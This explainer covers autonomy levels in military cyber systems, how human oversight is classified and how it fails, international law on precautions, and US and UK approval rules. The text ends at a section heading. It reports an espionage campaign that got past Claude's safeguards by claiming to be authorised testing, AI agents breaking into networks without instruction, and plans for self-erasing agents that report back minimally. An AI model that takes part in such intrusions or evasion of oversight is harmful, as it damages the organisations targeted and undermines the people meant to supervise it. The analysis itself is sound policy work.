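# Autonomy levels in military cyber systems and the precautions expected at machine speed

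## Military cyber systems that act on their own, and the rules that apply to them

An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out tasks through computer networks without real-time human control. Armed forces want such software to defend their own networks, by finding intruders and shutting them out, and to enter an adversary's networks to spy, disrupt or destroy. A person sets the goal and limits beforehand and switches the software on, but may have no chance to approve or correct what it does next. Governments agree that existing international law covers both cyber operations and autonomous weapons. The legal duties of the people who build, approve and run such software are less settled, and depend largely on what the software can do and where its effects fall.

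### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a collection from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) use "autonomy" to mean a system's ability to perform some task without real-time interaction with an operator. This autonomy is a matter of degree and belongs to particular functions rather than to the whole system. For example, a program might find its own route through a network but wait for a person's approval before deleting anything. The scales that grade autonomy start from this view of it.

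The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Tim McFarland, a legal researcher who wrote the collection's chapter on the concept, starts from a simple programming instruction, "if X happens, do A; otherwise do B." He imagines a cyber weapon whose code contains a description of one type of database. The weapon scans the network until it finds a match, then connects and does damage. Its developers selected the targets when they wrote the description, even though the weapon seems to an onlooker to select them itself. An ordinary firewall, which lets traffic through or blocks it by fixed rules, works in the same way and can run for long periods without attention. McFarland therefore treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise in advance, rather than as the absence of control. This matters for law because the choice of target can still be traced to a designer, an operator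 or a commander.

Stuxnet, the worm that came to light in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, fits the description. It needed human help to get into the plant, but once inside, as Liivoja and Väljataga recount, it manipulated data without live instructions from its makers. It needed only fixed rules to do this, to look for one make of industrial control software, and to stay inactive on computers that lacked it.

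Supervised AI is also common. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes NimbusAI, a US Army tool that searches huge stores of network data and identifies threats for an analyst, who then decides how to intercept them. The tool has little autonomy in the response, which is the function that matters most.

Learning makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. McFarland observes that, in practice, people reserve the word "autonomous" for systems whose exact steps nobody can foresee, usually because the surroundings are uncertain. Both fixed programs and learned models can surprise their owners in an unfamiliar network, but a learned model's designers also cannot determine its behaviour by reading the code.

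### Why armed forces delegate

The usual argument for letting these systems act on their own is speed, because a useful response in network defence may have to come within milliseconds. Military writers use "machine speed" for a pace at which a system acts faster than a person can understand and approve each action. Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, said in August 2026 that AI agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out a task in many steps) now compress months or years of attack preparation into minutes and seconds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. In an Army exercise in April 2026, 14 technology companies took part in a simulated 2027 cyber war in which the adversary's attacks adapted arguably faster than human defenders could follow. Breaking Defense quotes a suggestion made at the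 exercise that forces under such attack might accept a different level of risk than in peacetime.

Speed requires delegating a decision to a machine only when the damage would occur before a person could finish reviewing it. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That would be about ninety times faster, though Ceder gives no method for the comparison. But the work is analysis, which a person can review before anyone acts on it.

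The need for scale also pushes militaries toward autonomy, because skilled operators are scarce and their number limits how many operations a force can run at once. Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russian cyber operations had used up their initial technical resources and become cruder and more opportunistic, according to work by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment cited in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Running AI agents in parallel would loosen the limit set by the number of operators. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, made a more modest claim in her April 2026 written testimony to Congress, *CYBERCOM Posture*. She expects AI to automate activities "in lower risk areas" and free people for specialised work.

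Lost connections are also a problem, especially in offence. An operator cannot steer software inside an air-gapped network, which has no link to the outside, and even where a link exists, the traffic may reveal the intruder. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which draws on documents obtained by The Intercept, describes a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that enter a network, find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices, report back as little as possible and then erase themselves. Operators would set initial triggers for what and where to attack. Experts warned that such agents could pass through a water utility or a small business on the way to their targets. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool.

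ECHOTRIBBLE also casts some doubt on an older view of which systems raise the hardest legal problems. Liivoja and Väljataga argued in 2021 that offensive capabilities were not necessarily the most troublesome, because a force generally builds each one for a single operation and lawyers can study the target and expected effects in detail. They worried more about defensive systems that reach into adversary networks, because these identify the threat, trace its source, and choose the response and its timing. Their concern about defensive systems still looks right, but their argument about offensive ones is weaker for an agent that finds further targets by itself.

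### From a 2016 contest to late 2026

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in 2016. Competing systems looked for flaws in software, patched their own copies and exploited the flaws in their rivals' copies, all without human help. They also had to decide which programs to patch, which teams to attack and where to spend limited resources. A system named Mayhem won. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at West Point's Army Cyber Institute, points out that the systems handled only predefined file formats and classes of flaw, and that their methods did not carry over to varied software and networks.

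DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ran in 2024 and 2025, moved to real open-source software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), DARPA, the challenge's sponsor, reports that AI agents found and fixed flaws faster than human teams in some cases.

Progress on attack has been faster. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level offensive tests until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late autumn, as Just Security reports. Dotterrer and colleagues add that the newest models can increasingly attack networks of several machines without the special frameworks that earlier ones needed, though they still judge current agents unready for real operations. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on that judgement. Help Net Security reports that in the months before October, AI agents with no instruction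 to attack anything broke into Australian government computers and the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can evidently get into real networks, but for military use they must also do so reliably and against only the intended target, which is harder.

The best-known case of deliberate use is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to target about thirty organisations, and got round its safeguards by presenting the work as authorised testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic says AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, while people made strategic decisions such as which targets to choose and whether to take data out.

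Accounts differ on how autonomous this campaign was. Dotterrer and colleagues call it "fully automated", which goes further than Anthropic's own figure, while the Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt it was as autonomous or as successful as the company reported. Anthropic's percentage is a poor guide to the legal position because it measures only how much of the work the software did. People still decided whom to target and what to take, and those are the decisions a lawyer would ask about first.

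US policy now openly favours this kind of software. In its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, the White House promised to adopt agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues a goal with limited supervision, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, requested $138 million for its AI programme in fiscal year 2027, compared with $5 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). It expects to need $124 million in 2028, then $50 million and $47 million. Agentic frameworks are only one of many listed purposes, most of which are data analysis, planning, malware study and shared infrastructure. The increase is therefore better evidence of demand for AI in general than for autonomous systems. On the offensive side, the US awarded contracts worth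 up to $12.6 million in 2025 to Twenty, a start-up that aims to automate break-ins, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025).

Officials describe their present practice more cautiously. A person is "in the loop" when they approve each action, "on the loop" when they watch and can stop the system, and "out of the loop" when they cannot step in during the operation. Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, said that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), and Army Cyber Command says that all its agents still work with a human in the loop. Yet the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project requires an agent that works "with minimal human oversight", according to its project page. Another Army effort, Project Griffin,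 seeks agents that detect and respond to threats autonomously, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Both sets of statements can be true, since the officials are describing what the Army runs today and the projects concern what it wants to buy.

Less public detail is available from other countries. In Sweden, KTH's *SAC3S* describes a research project in which an attacking agent from the defence research agency FOI faced a defending agent from the university in a digital copy of a network.

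Legal scholars who have looked for public reports of a state using an autonomous cyber capability in an armed conflict have found none. This finding makes sense only for more adaptive systems, because the broad definition of such a capability includes firewalls, which armies at war certainly run. The lack of reports is also rather weak evidence that no such use has occurred, because states keep these operations secret. Just Security notes that cyber operations accompanied the recent American operations in Venezuela and Iran, but its account does not establish that the software ran without human control.

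### The example system

The duties are easier to test on a hypothetical case. In this one, an agent guards a military logistics network of 5,000 machines and takes 10 actions a minute. The agent is not based on a real system, and the numbers are only for the arithmetic.

The agent can do three things:

- isolate one of its own machines from the rest of the network;
- block traffic at the network's boundary;
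- disable a hostile server abroad.

The server is in a third state, neither the defender nor the state behind the attack. It also runs a clinic's booking system.

At ten actions a minute, a reviewer who needed a minute for each action could check only one in ten. If a fault led the agent to isolate a different machine with every action, the whole network would be down after 500 minutes, a little over eight hours, even if the agent took no hostile action abroad. The pace is the same for all three powers, but mistakes affect different people. A mistaken isolation halts the force's own supply work, a mistaken block may cut off a supplier or a civilian contractor, and a mistaken strike on the server harms patients in a country outside the conflict.

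### The law in armed conflict and outside it

Legal duties fall on people and states, not software. Liivoja and Väljataga therefore ask whether people can comply with the law while using an autonomous system, and object to the common question of whether the system itself can comply. If the system cannot make an assessment that the law requires, a person has to make it beforehand or step in during the operation, or the operator has to restrict the surroundings in which the system works. Some combination of these measures will most likely be needed.

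International humanitarian law (IHL) governs armed conflict and is also called the law of armed conflict. Its main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding customary law.

Distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. The server in the example could qualify through its use if enemy forces attack through it, even though a clinic also depends on it. Software can easily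 match an address against a list, but it is much harder to establish that the machine at that address still has the same use as when an officer approved the list.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm, such as a clinic's lost appointments, against a military advantage, such as keeping supply lorries moving. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. States disagree on whether the loss of a booking system counts as harm for this purpose, and on which cyber operations are "attacks".

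Precautions are the practical steps for applying the other two principles. Article 57 of the Protocol obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. It also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks. For the example system, someone must at least find out what else the server hosts and consider whether a block at the boundary would protect the network equally well.

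The rules on attacks apply only in armed conflict, and much hostile cyber activity takes place outside it. There the main questions are whether an operation violates another state's sovereignty, intervenes in its affairs or amounts to a use of force. A state that suffers an unlawful act may answer with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act short of force that aims to make the other state stop. Good intentions may not help if the software goes astray: Liivoja and Väljataga hold that an inadvertent breach of sovereignty is still a breach. (The United Kingdom, among others, disputes that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace at all.)

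One action by the example system can raise both sets of questions. Suppose the defender is at war with state A, whose forces attack through the server in state B. IHL applies between the defender and A. The defender is not in an armed conflict with B, so it needs another justification, under the law of neutrality and the ordinary rules between states, for switching off a machine on B's territory. Isolating one of the defender's own machines raises no such difficulty. The agent cannot tell from network traffic which of these situations it is in. Its operators have to settle that before they switch it on, and again whenever the political situation changes.

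## Classifying a system by what it decides without a person

Anyone assessing or approving the agent on the logistics network first needs to know which decisions it makes without a person. Several scales describe this, but they measure different things, and two of them use the same numbers for different arrangements. These differences matter because orders, contracts and policies often cite a level without explaining it.

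### What the person can still do

The most familiar scale (in, on and out of the loop) measures only a person's opportunity to intervene, so a spam filter and a program that wipes foreign servers can both be classed as out of the loop. It also omits how much the machine contributed before the person became involved. An officer who approves a strike makes the final decision, but if software found the target, identified it and ranked it above the alternatives, the officer is mostly accepting the software's analysis.

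In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a human-factors model that splits a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gives each its own level of automation. NimbusAI, the Army tool that sorts network data for an analyst, scores high on gathering and analysis and low on deciding and acting. A simple script that an operator aims at an address has roughly the opposite profile, because a person does everything except the final act. Averaging the four levels would put both tools somewhere in the middle, even though only NimbusAI's mistakes have to get past an analyst before they do harm.

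Deciding and acting can also be automated to different degrees. McFarland, in the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, lists several, citing a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Software may work out the options and leave the choice to a person, or recommend one option. It may start acting and give the operator a chance to override it. Or it may finish the task and report afterwards, or not report at all. The override case is the hardest to classify, because a person is on the loop only if the operator has enough time to intervene.

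### A scale borrowed from driving

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation to security tools. His scale, from 0 to 5, scores a tool on four tasks: planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them and mitigating them. Level 0 means no tools, which he considers impossible in practice because even a command terminal is a tool. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and uses software such as Metasploit, a standard kit for running exploits. At Level 2, a language model helps with the plan and the person carries it out. Level 3 tools plan, scan and exploit by themselves in well-defined scenarios, but need a person for unusual cases and for mitigation. Level 4 tools also handle mitigation, still under human oversight. Level 5 covers every task in all conditions, and no system had reached it when he wrote.

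Mayoral-Vilches mainly wanted to stop vendors from overstating how autonomous their products are. XBOW, an AI tool that tests systems by attacking them, topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of security flaws. Its maker advertised it as fully autonomous, but the company's security team reviewed the reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches warns that buyers who believe such a claim may reduce their oversight when they most need it. His own position also deserves some caution because his company develops CAI, his example of a Level 4 tool.

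The scale fits military defence rather poorly. Levels 4 and 5 have identical scores on all four tasks and differ only in the conditions the tool can handle and the oversight it needs. The scale also places exploitation before mitigation, so a system that isolates machines and blocks traffic but never attacks has no natural place on it. Nor does the level determine what the person does. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) matches the levels to three ways of working with AI, and the ranges overlap. Level 4 appears both where a person makes the final decision and where the AI acts independently under oversight, and a commander would want to know which applied.

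### A ceiling for each class of action

The scale in Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to actions rather than systems, and comes with rules for how high each class of action may go. It has five levels:

- **L0:** a person does the work.
- **L1:** the machine proposes, and a person decides and acts.
- **L2, in the loop:** the machine acts once a person has approved that particular action.
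- **L3, on the loop:** an accountable person sets an "envelope" beforehand, meaning a class of actions with limits on them. The machine acts inside it while a supervisor watches, can halt it and later audits a sample.
- **L4, out of the loop:** people learn of the action afterwards or not at all.

Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are about whether people mean L2 or L3. He uses five criteria to set the highest level of autonomy allowed. Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong. Reversibility is how quickly someone can undo the action, and he ranks this highest because an error that can be undone is only a setback. Time-criticality compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. Verifiability is whether an independent check exists. Adversarial exposure is whether an opponent can shape the information the machine acts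 on.

An action may reach L4 only if it does well on consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure. L3 suits actions that are too fast for human review but can be either reversed or independently checked, and actions that miss only one condition for L4. Severe or irreversible actions belong at L2 if there is time for an informed review. The machine may only advise if an action has no independent check and is either severe or open to manipulation. The uncomfortable result for network defence is that the machine may not take actions that are too urgent for a person to review but too hard to undo or verify for L3.

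Ghanem also proposes a way to measure whether a check is independent. If one AI model checks another and both learned from similar data, they may well make the same mistakes. He compares the errors that get past the checker with the number that independence would predict:

ρ = P_esc / (P_emit × P_miss)

Here P_emit is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, P_miss is the share of independently planted errors that the checker misses, and P_esc is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved by the checker. Suppose 2 percent of the example agent's actions are mistakes and its checker misses 10 percent of planted errors. If the agent's and checker's errors were independent, 0.2 percent of actions would be undetected mistakes, or about 29 of the 14,400 actions in a day. If the actual share is 0.6 percent, ρ is 3 and about 86 mistakes go undetected each day.

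Ghanem argues for the framework but reports no experiment, leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to policy, and wrote for civilian software security. The framework needs two additions for military use. Its criteria score one action at a time, so they can miss harm that accumulates. Isolating one machine is minor and reversible, but isolating all 5,000 stops the supply work, so the envelope needs a cap on the total. The criteria also omit whose computer the action affects and which country it is in, which may matter most to a lawyer.

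### What US Directive 3000.09 covers

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, ties categories of autonomy to approvals. The categories depend mainly on who selects the target rather than on how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without intervention by an operator. Such a system is human-supervised if operators can monitor it and halt an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch.

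The category helps determine whether a weapon needs a senior review on top of the ordinary weapons review. Before formal development begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the system. The system needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Critics object that a weapon classed as semi-autonomous can escape the senior review even if it finds and attacks the individual target by itself.

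The Directive also sets standards for testing. A system must work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again.

The current text of these rules expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and the 2012 version also excluded cyber systems. Liivoja and Väljataga, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, explain that the drafters left cyber out because they were short of time and did not want to complicate an already difficult subject. The exclusion is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon considered autonomous cyber weapons safer.

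The 2023 text was still the current policy in spring 2026. Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of any change to the policy within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

American cyber systems therefore come under more general rules. The law of war applies to them, as does the ordinary legal review where a capability counts as a weapon. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Authority for each cyber operation comes from separate orders, many of them classified. The public rules do not classify cyber systems by whether a person or the system selects the target. The ethical principles also apply only to AI, so a program with fixed rules, like Stuxnet, falls outside both the principles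 and the Directive even though it selects its targets without an operator.

A physical weapon that chose and struck a foreign target by itself, as the agent could with the server, would be a candidate for the senior review. Because of the exclusion, the Directive does not require this review for the agent, which is software. A force could still use the Directive's categories for its own cyber systems, and they would work reasonably well for the strike on the server. They would be of little use for classifying isolation and blocking, which have no enemy target in the usual sense.

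### One level or several

In a 2018 blog post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja argue that autonomy is better thought of across several spectrums. They give the example of an aircraft that takes off, navigates and refuels by itself while a person on the ground controls its weapon. The aircraft has no autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, the focus of the diplomatic debate. But its navigation can still endanger civilians, and in their view the duty of constant care applies to it. In a cyber operation, the equivalent of navigation would be the steps before any damage, such as moving through a hospital's network to reach a military one.

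Their objection to overall categories applies only to sorting systems by machine complexity alone, as people do when they separate "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" systems. McFarland's chapter shows that writers use these words inconsistently. Some call a system autonomous when it adapts its behaviour, others when it passes some threshold of complexity, and others when it has a degree of independence from its operator. Mayoral-Vilches uses the first definition, so he would call a worm with fixed rules automated, however long it ran without instructions. Unpredictability is no better for separating the categories. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist who wrote another chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's collection, points out that almost all nontrivial systems contain bugs and that nobody can foresee all the data they will receive.

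Categories based on the human role are more useful, but a system can fall into several at once because autonomy belongs to particular functions. McFarland adds that the level of autonomy can change during an operation, for example when a system that normally works unassisted refers an unexpected problem to its operator.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The United Kingdom replied in 2019 that focusing on those functions alone is unlikely to ensure human control (quoted in Jensen, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2020). In the British view, control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards over the whole life of a system, from development to use.

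Stuxnet shows the appeal of the life-cycle view. Nobody could step in at the moment it damaged equipment. But researchers at the security firm Symantec, whose reconstruction McFarland cites, thought its makers would have needed the plant's design documents, a replica of its control equipment for testing, and perhaps six months of work by five to ten core developers. The label "out of the loop" omits this preparation. However, early safeguards go out of date, as a target list does when a server's use changes. The life-cycle view is probably right about where most of the control lies, but it still matters who can intervene at the end.

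There is still a good case for simple labels. A commander can write "no tool may run out of the loop" into an order, and an inspector can look for evidence that someone was able to stop each tool. Directive 3000.09 has practical force partly because a system's category can mean that a senior official must sign off on it. A page of scores is harder to enforce, since two assessors may fill it in differently and an operator under pressure will not consult it. Yet the US government itself accepts that one label will not suit a whole system. In a 2018 paper, it explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment can differ between functions of the same weapon.

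Labeling each action rather than the whole system removes most of this conflict. For example, the rule "The agent may isolate machines with a human on the loop, but may disable servers only with a human in the loop" is short enough to include in an order, and an auditor can check it.

### A procedure, applied to the example system

An assessor can classify a system in four steps:

1. List every action it can take, including apparent housekeeping such as copying itself, deleting logs or installing an update.
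2. For each action, write down who gathers the information, who analyses it, who decides and who acts.
3. Record what the system may change about its own plan.
4. Record whether a person can in practice intervene, with the time available and the time needed.

The third step needs care because "adaptive" covers very different things. McFarland mentions radars that adjust their sensitivity as background noise changes, and viruses that rewrite their code to avoid detection while keeping the same function. Other systems continue to learn in service, so they may come to follow rules that nobody wrote. In all these cases the purpose stays fixed while the steps change. An assessor should therefore note whether the system can alter a setting, a sequence of steps, its choice of targets or its own limits. At every level of Ghanem's scale, only people may change the envelope or retrain any model in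 use.

Suppose the defenders let the example agent isolate machines and block traffic without asking, while an officer watches. Isolated machines rejoin the network automatically after a set time, and blocks expire after an hour. The agent must wait for an officer's approval before it disables the server abroad. The officer has 30 minutes to decide and needs 20 to find out who else uses the server.

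| | Isolate one of its own machines | Block traffic at the boundary | Disable the server abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | Agent | Agent | Agent, plus an analyst who checks who else uses the server |
| Analyses it | Agent | Agent | Agent proposes, analyst checks |
| Decides | Agent, up to a cap | Agent, up to a cap | Officer |
| Acts | Agent | Agent | Agent, after approval |
| May change about its own plan | Which machines, and in what order | Which sources, and for how long up to an hour | Nothing after approval |
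| Time available ÷ time needed for review | 6 seconds ÷ 60 seconds = 0.1 | 6 seconds ÷ 60 seconds = 0.1 | 30 minutes ÷ 20 minutes = 1.5 |
| Can a person intervene in practice? | Can halt the agent, but cannot check each action | Can halt the agent, but cannot check each action | Yes, until the agent acts |
| Loop label | On | On | In |
| Ceiling on Ghanem's scale | L3 if someone has tested the automatic return, otherwise L2 | L3, with expiry and a rate limit | L2 with an independent check of the target, otherwise L1 |

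No single label describes this system well. On a day with one request to disable the server, "on the loop" is correct for 14,399 of the 14,400 actions. The exception is disabling the server, which could harm patients in another country, and a reader of the label would wrongly conclude that the agent may do it without approval. If an order instead put every action in the loop, at ten actions a minute and a minute per review, the defenders would need ten reviewers on duty at all times, or would have to slow the agent to a tenth of its speed with one reviewer. They would gain little from reviewing isolations that reverse themselves.

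The last row depends on facts the defenders may not have. An attacker can route traffic through an innocent machine to provoke a response, so adversarial exposure is high for the strike. If the only evidence against the server is the agent's reading of the traffic, the agent should only advise. An officer's approval adds little when the officer sees only the agent's conclusion, which is why Ghanem wants reviewers to form a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation.

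### How labels go wrong

The most serious error is to call a system supervised when nobody can act in time. Suppose the defenders change one setting, so that the agent treats 30 seconds of silence as consent to disable the server. The officer still needs 20 minutes, so the ratio in the table falls from 1.5 to 0.025. The system may still be labelled "in the loop", but the agent will usually disable the server before anyone has examined the strike. Ghanem would not count this as oversight, because he requires the officer to have enough time, information and competence for the decision. If the machine has a known error rate and its log contains no operator overrides, the operator is not really reviewing its decisions.

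A broken connection has the same effect, because an agent on the loop at launch goes out of the loop when its link fails, unless it stops by itself. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project calls for agents that report back as little as possible, and a supervisor probably could not watch such an agent closely enough to halt a particular action.

Human review can also cover the wrong function. XBOW's staff checked its reports before sending them to HackerOne, which kept false findings from reaching customers, but by then the tool had already scanned and attacked the systems it was testing. A military programme could make the same mistake by having an analyst approve every intelligence report while the agent chooses on its own which networks to enter. It would be true that the programme had a human in the loop, but nobody would be reviewing the decision most likely to break the law.

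The same level number can mean different things on different scales. "Level 4" on the scale adapted from driving still involves human oversight, while L4 on the bounded-autonomy scale means that people learn of the action afterwards or never. A contract that caps a system at "Level 4" could permit what its author meant to forbid. "Semi-autonomous" is also ambiguous. In the Directive it means that an operator selected the target, whereas Mayoral-Vilches uses it for tools that can run a whole attack but need help with unusual cases. It is safer to write out the action and what the person must be able to do about it.

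A correct label can become outdated when the system changes. A software update may give the agent a new action, and a faster model may leave less time for review. If the agent went from 10 actions a minute to 100, an officer who could once examine one isolation in ten could examine only one in a hundred. The system would still be labelled "on the loop", so the assessor should repeat the classification whenever the system's speed, its list of actions or its freedom to revise its plan changes.

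## Assessing the risk and deciding who must approve it

Once the defenders know which decisions their agent makes by itself, the next questions are whether it may run and how senior the person who decides must be. The autonomy level alone is a poor basis for answering them, because it describes how much the agent does without a person but not what happens if the agent is wrong.

### What makes a system dangerous

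The severity of a mistake and the chance of undoing it usually matter most. A system that can spread may also do harm far from where its operators released it. A system that works through shared civilian infrastructure, such as a hosting company or a software supplier, can hurt people who have no connection with the target. Adaptiveness adds risk because a test covers only how the system behaved when it was tested. Risk also depends on how well the operators know the system's surroundings. The defenders can keep an inventory of their own 5,000 machines, but all they know about the server abroad is what an analyst finds in 20 minutes.

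A system with little autonomy can do great damage. A short script that erases every disk at an address an operator types in would score near the bottom of any autonomy scale, because it chooses nothing and a person starts it by hand. But if the operator mistakenly types the address of a company that stores records for several hospitals, the script could erase all of those records.

At the other extreme, the finalists' systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge worked under a strict ban on human help. According to Ghanem, they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those. A bad patch in the contest could do little more than lose a team points. Ghanem would likewise let a machine run attacks against an isolated copy of a network under supervision, but would require a person to approve each attack on a live one, even if the tool is the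 same.

NotPetya is the standard example of harm from uncontrolled spread. In June 2017 this destructive program entered Ukrainian companies through an update to widely used accounting software, then copied itself from machine to machine and spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies. It disrupted the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It also hit firms in Russia, whose military the American and British governments later blamed for the attack. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

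NotPetya had about as much autonomy as Stuxnet but did more harm, mostly because its designers had not limited the damage as Stuxnet's had. Stuxnet spread beyond the plant it was built for but stayed inactive on most other computers, whereas NotPetya destroyed data on ordinary business machines wherever it spread.

### The British procedure

One of the most detailed public procedures is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to military AI at every level of autonomy, from personnel software to autonomous vehicles. Assessors must consider that higher autonomy usually leaves less room for human decisions, and they must analyse the impact of each autonomy level if a system has several. However, the directive covers only AI and distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones that perform pre-programmed actions,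 so a program like NotPetya might fall outside it.

The procedure starts at the beginning of the project, with legal advice and an ethical risk assessment. The team must identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effect on each group. For the example agent, this list would include supply staff, outside contractors and the clinic's patients.

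The team then gives each "use case" an overall grade that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The grade determines who must approve the project:

| Ethical risk grade | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or agency that owns the project, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |

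For risks graded major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. Existing policy gives special attention to AI that contributes to physical force and to novel or contentious applications. An agent that disables servers in foreign countries would probably count as contentious.

The approval level depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. A well-guarded system deserves a lower grade than an unguarded one, but this rule also means that an untested control can move the decision to a more junior official. Suppose an assessor thinks an unsupervised strike on the server would be a severe risk, and that the officer's approval reduces it to moderate. The decision then moves from the top of the ministry to the service that owns the agent, because of a 20-minute check that may never have caught a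 mistake. (The directive leaves the detailed scoring to separate guidance, so these grades are only guesses.) The assessor could guard against this by recording the grade both with and without the controls, and using the lower one only after testing them.

Who must approve the agent also depends on how the defenders define the use case. If they treat the agent as one use case, the possible strike on the server determines who must approve all of it, including the isolation of the force's own machines. If they split it in two, local officials could approve isolation and blocking, while the strike would need approval from someone more senior. The split makes sense here because the risks differ, but it also lets a project team put the routine parts into service before anyone senior has looked at the whole.

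### Operating conditions and reassessment

Approval covers only the conditions in which the team has shown that the system works, which JSP 936 calls the operational design domain. For the agent, this domain could be the logistics network of 5,000 machines, with the software versions and traffic volumes used in testing. The team must also limit where the system acts, for how long or what it does, to make the risk easier to estimate. The one-hour expiry on blocks would be one such limit.

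Testers must try realistic cases at the edges of this domain and show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. During use, operators must monitor the system's surroundings and its performance. If an ally connected its own network to the logistics network, the agent could leave its approved domain without any change to its code.

Several changes require another look at the risk:

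- A material change to the system's scope or outputs requires a new ethical risk assessment if it may alter the overall risk.
- A new context of use requires a fresh check of how people control the system and who is accountable.
- An update or retraining requires tests of the old behaviour as well as the new.
- If another organisation takes over the system, its responsible AI officer must understand and accept the risk.

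If severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk, the directive also requires the ministry to halt deployment or development safely until it can manage the risk. A system in service that behaves outside its acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

It is less clear how well this works in practice. The directive's cover note describes many of its requirements as an "ideal end state", because the supporting tools were still in development. A year later, the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) said that the implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage", and that most risks are managed locally, with project leaders escalating the more significant ones. The official who wants the system in service may therefore be the first to decide how dangerous it is. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require,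 independent ethics assurance for projects with significant risk.

### The American rules

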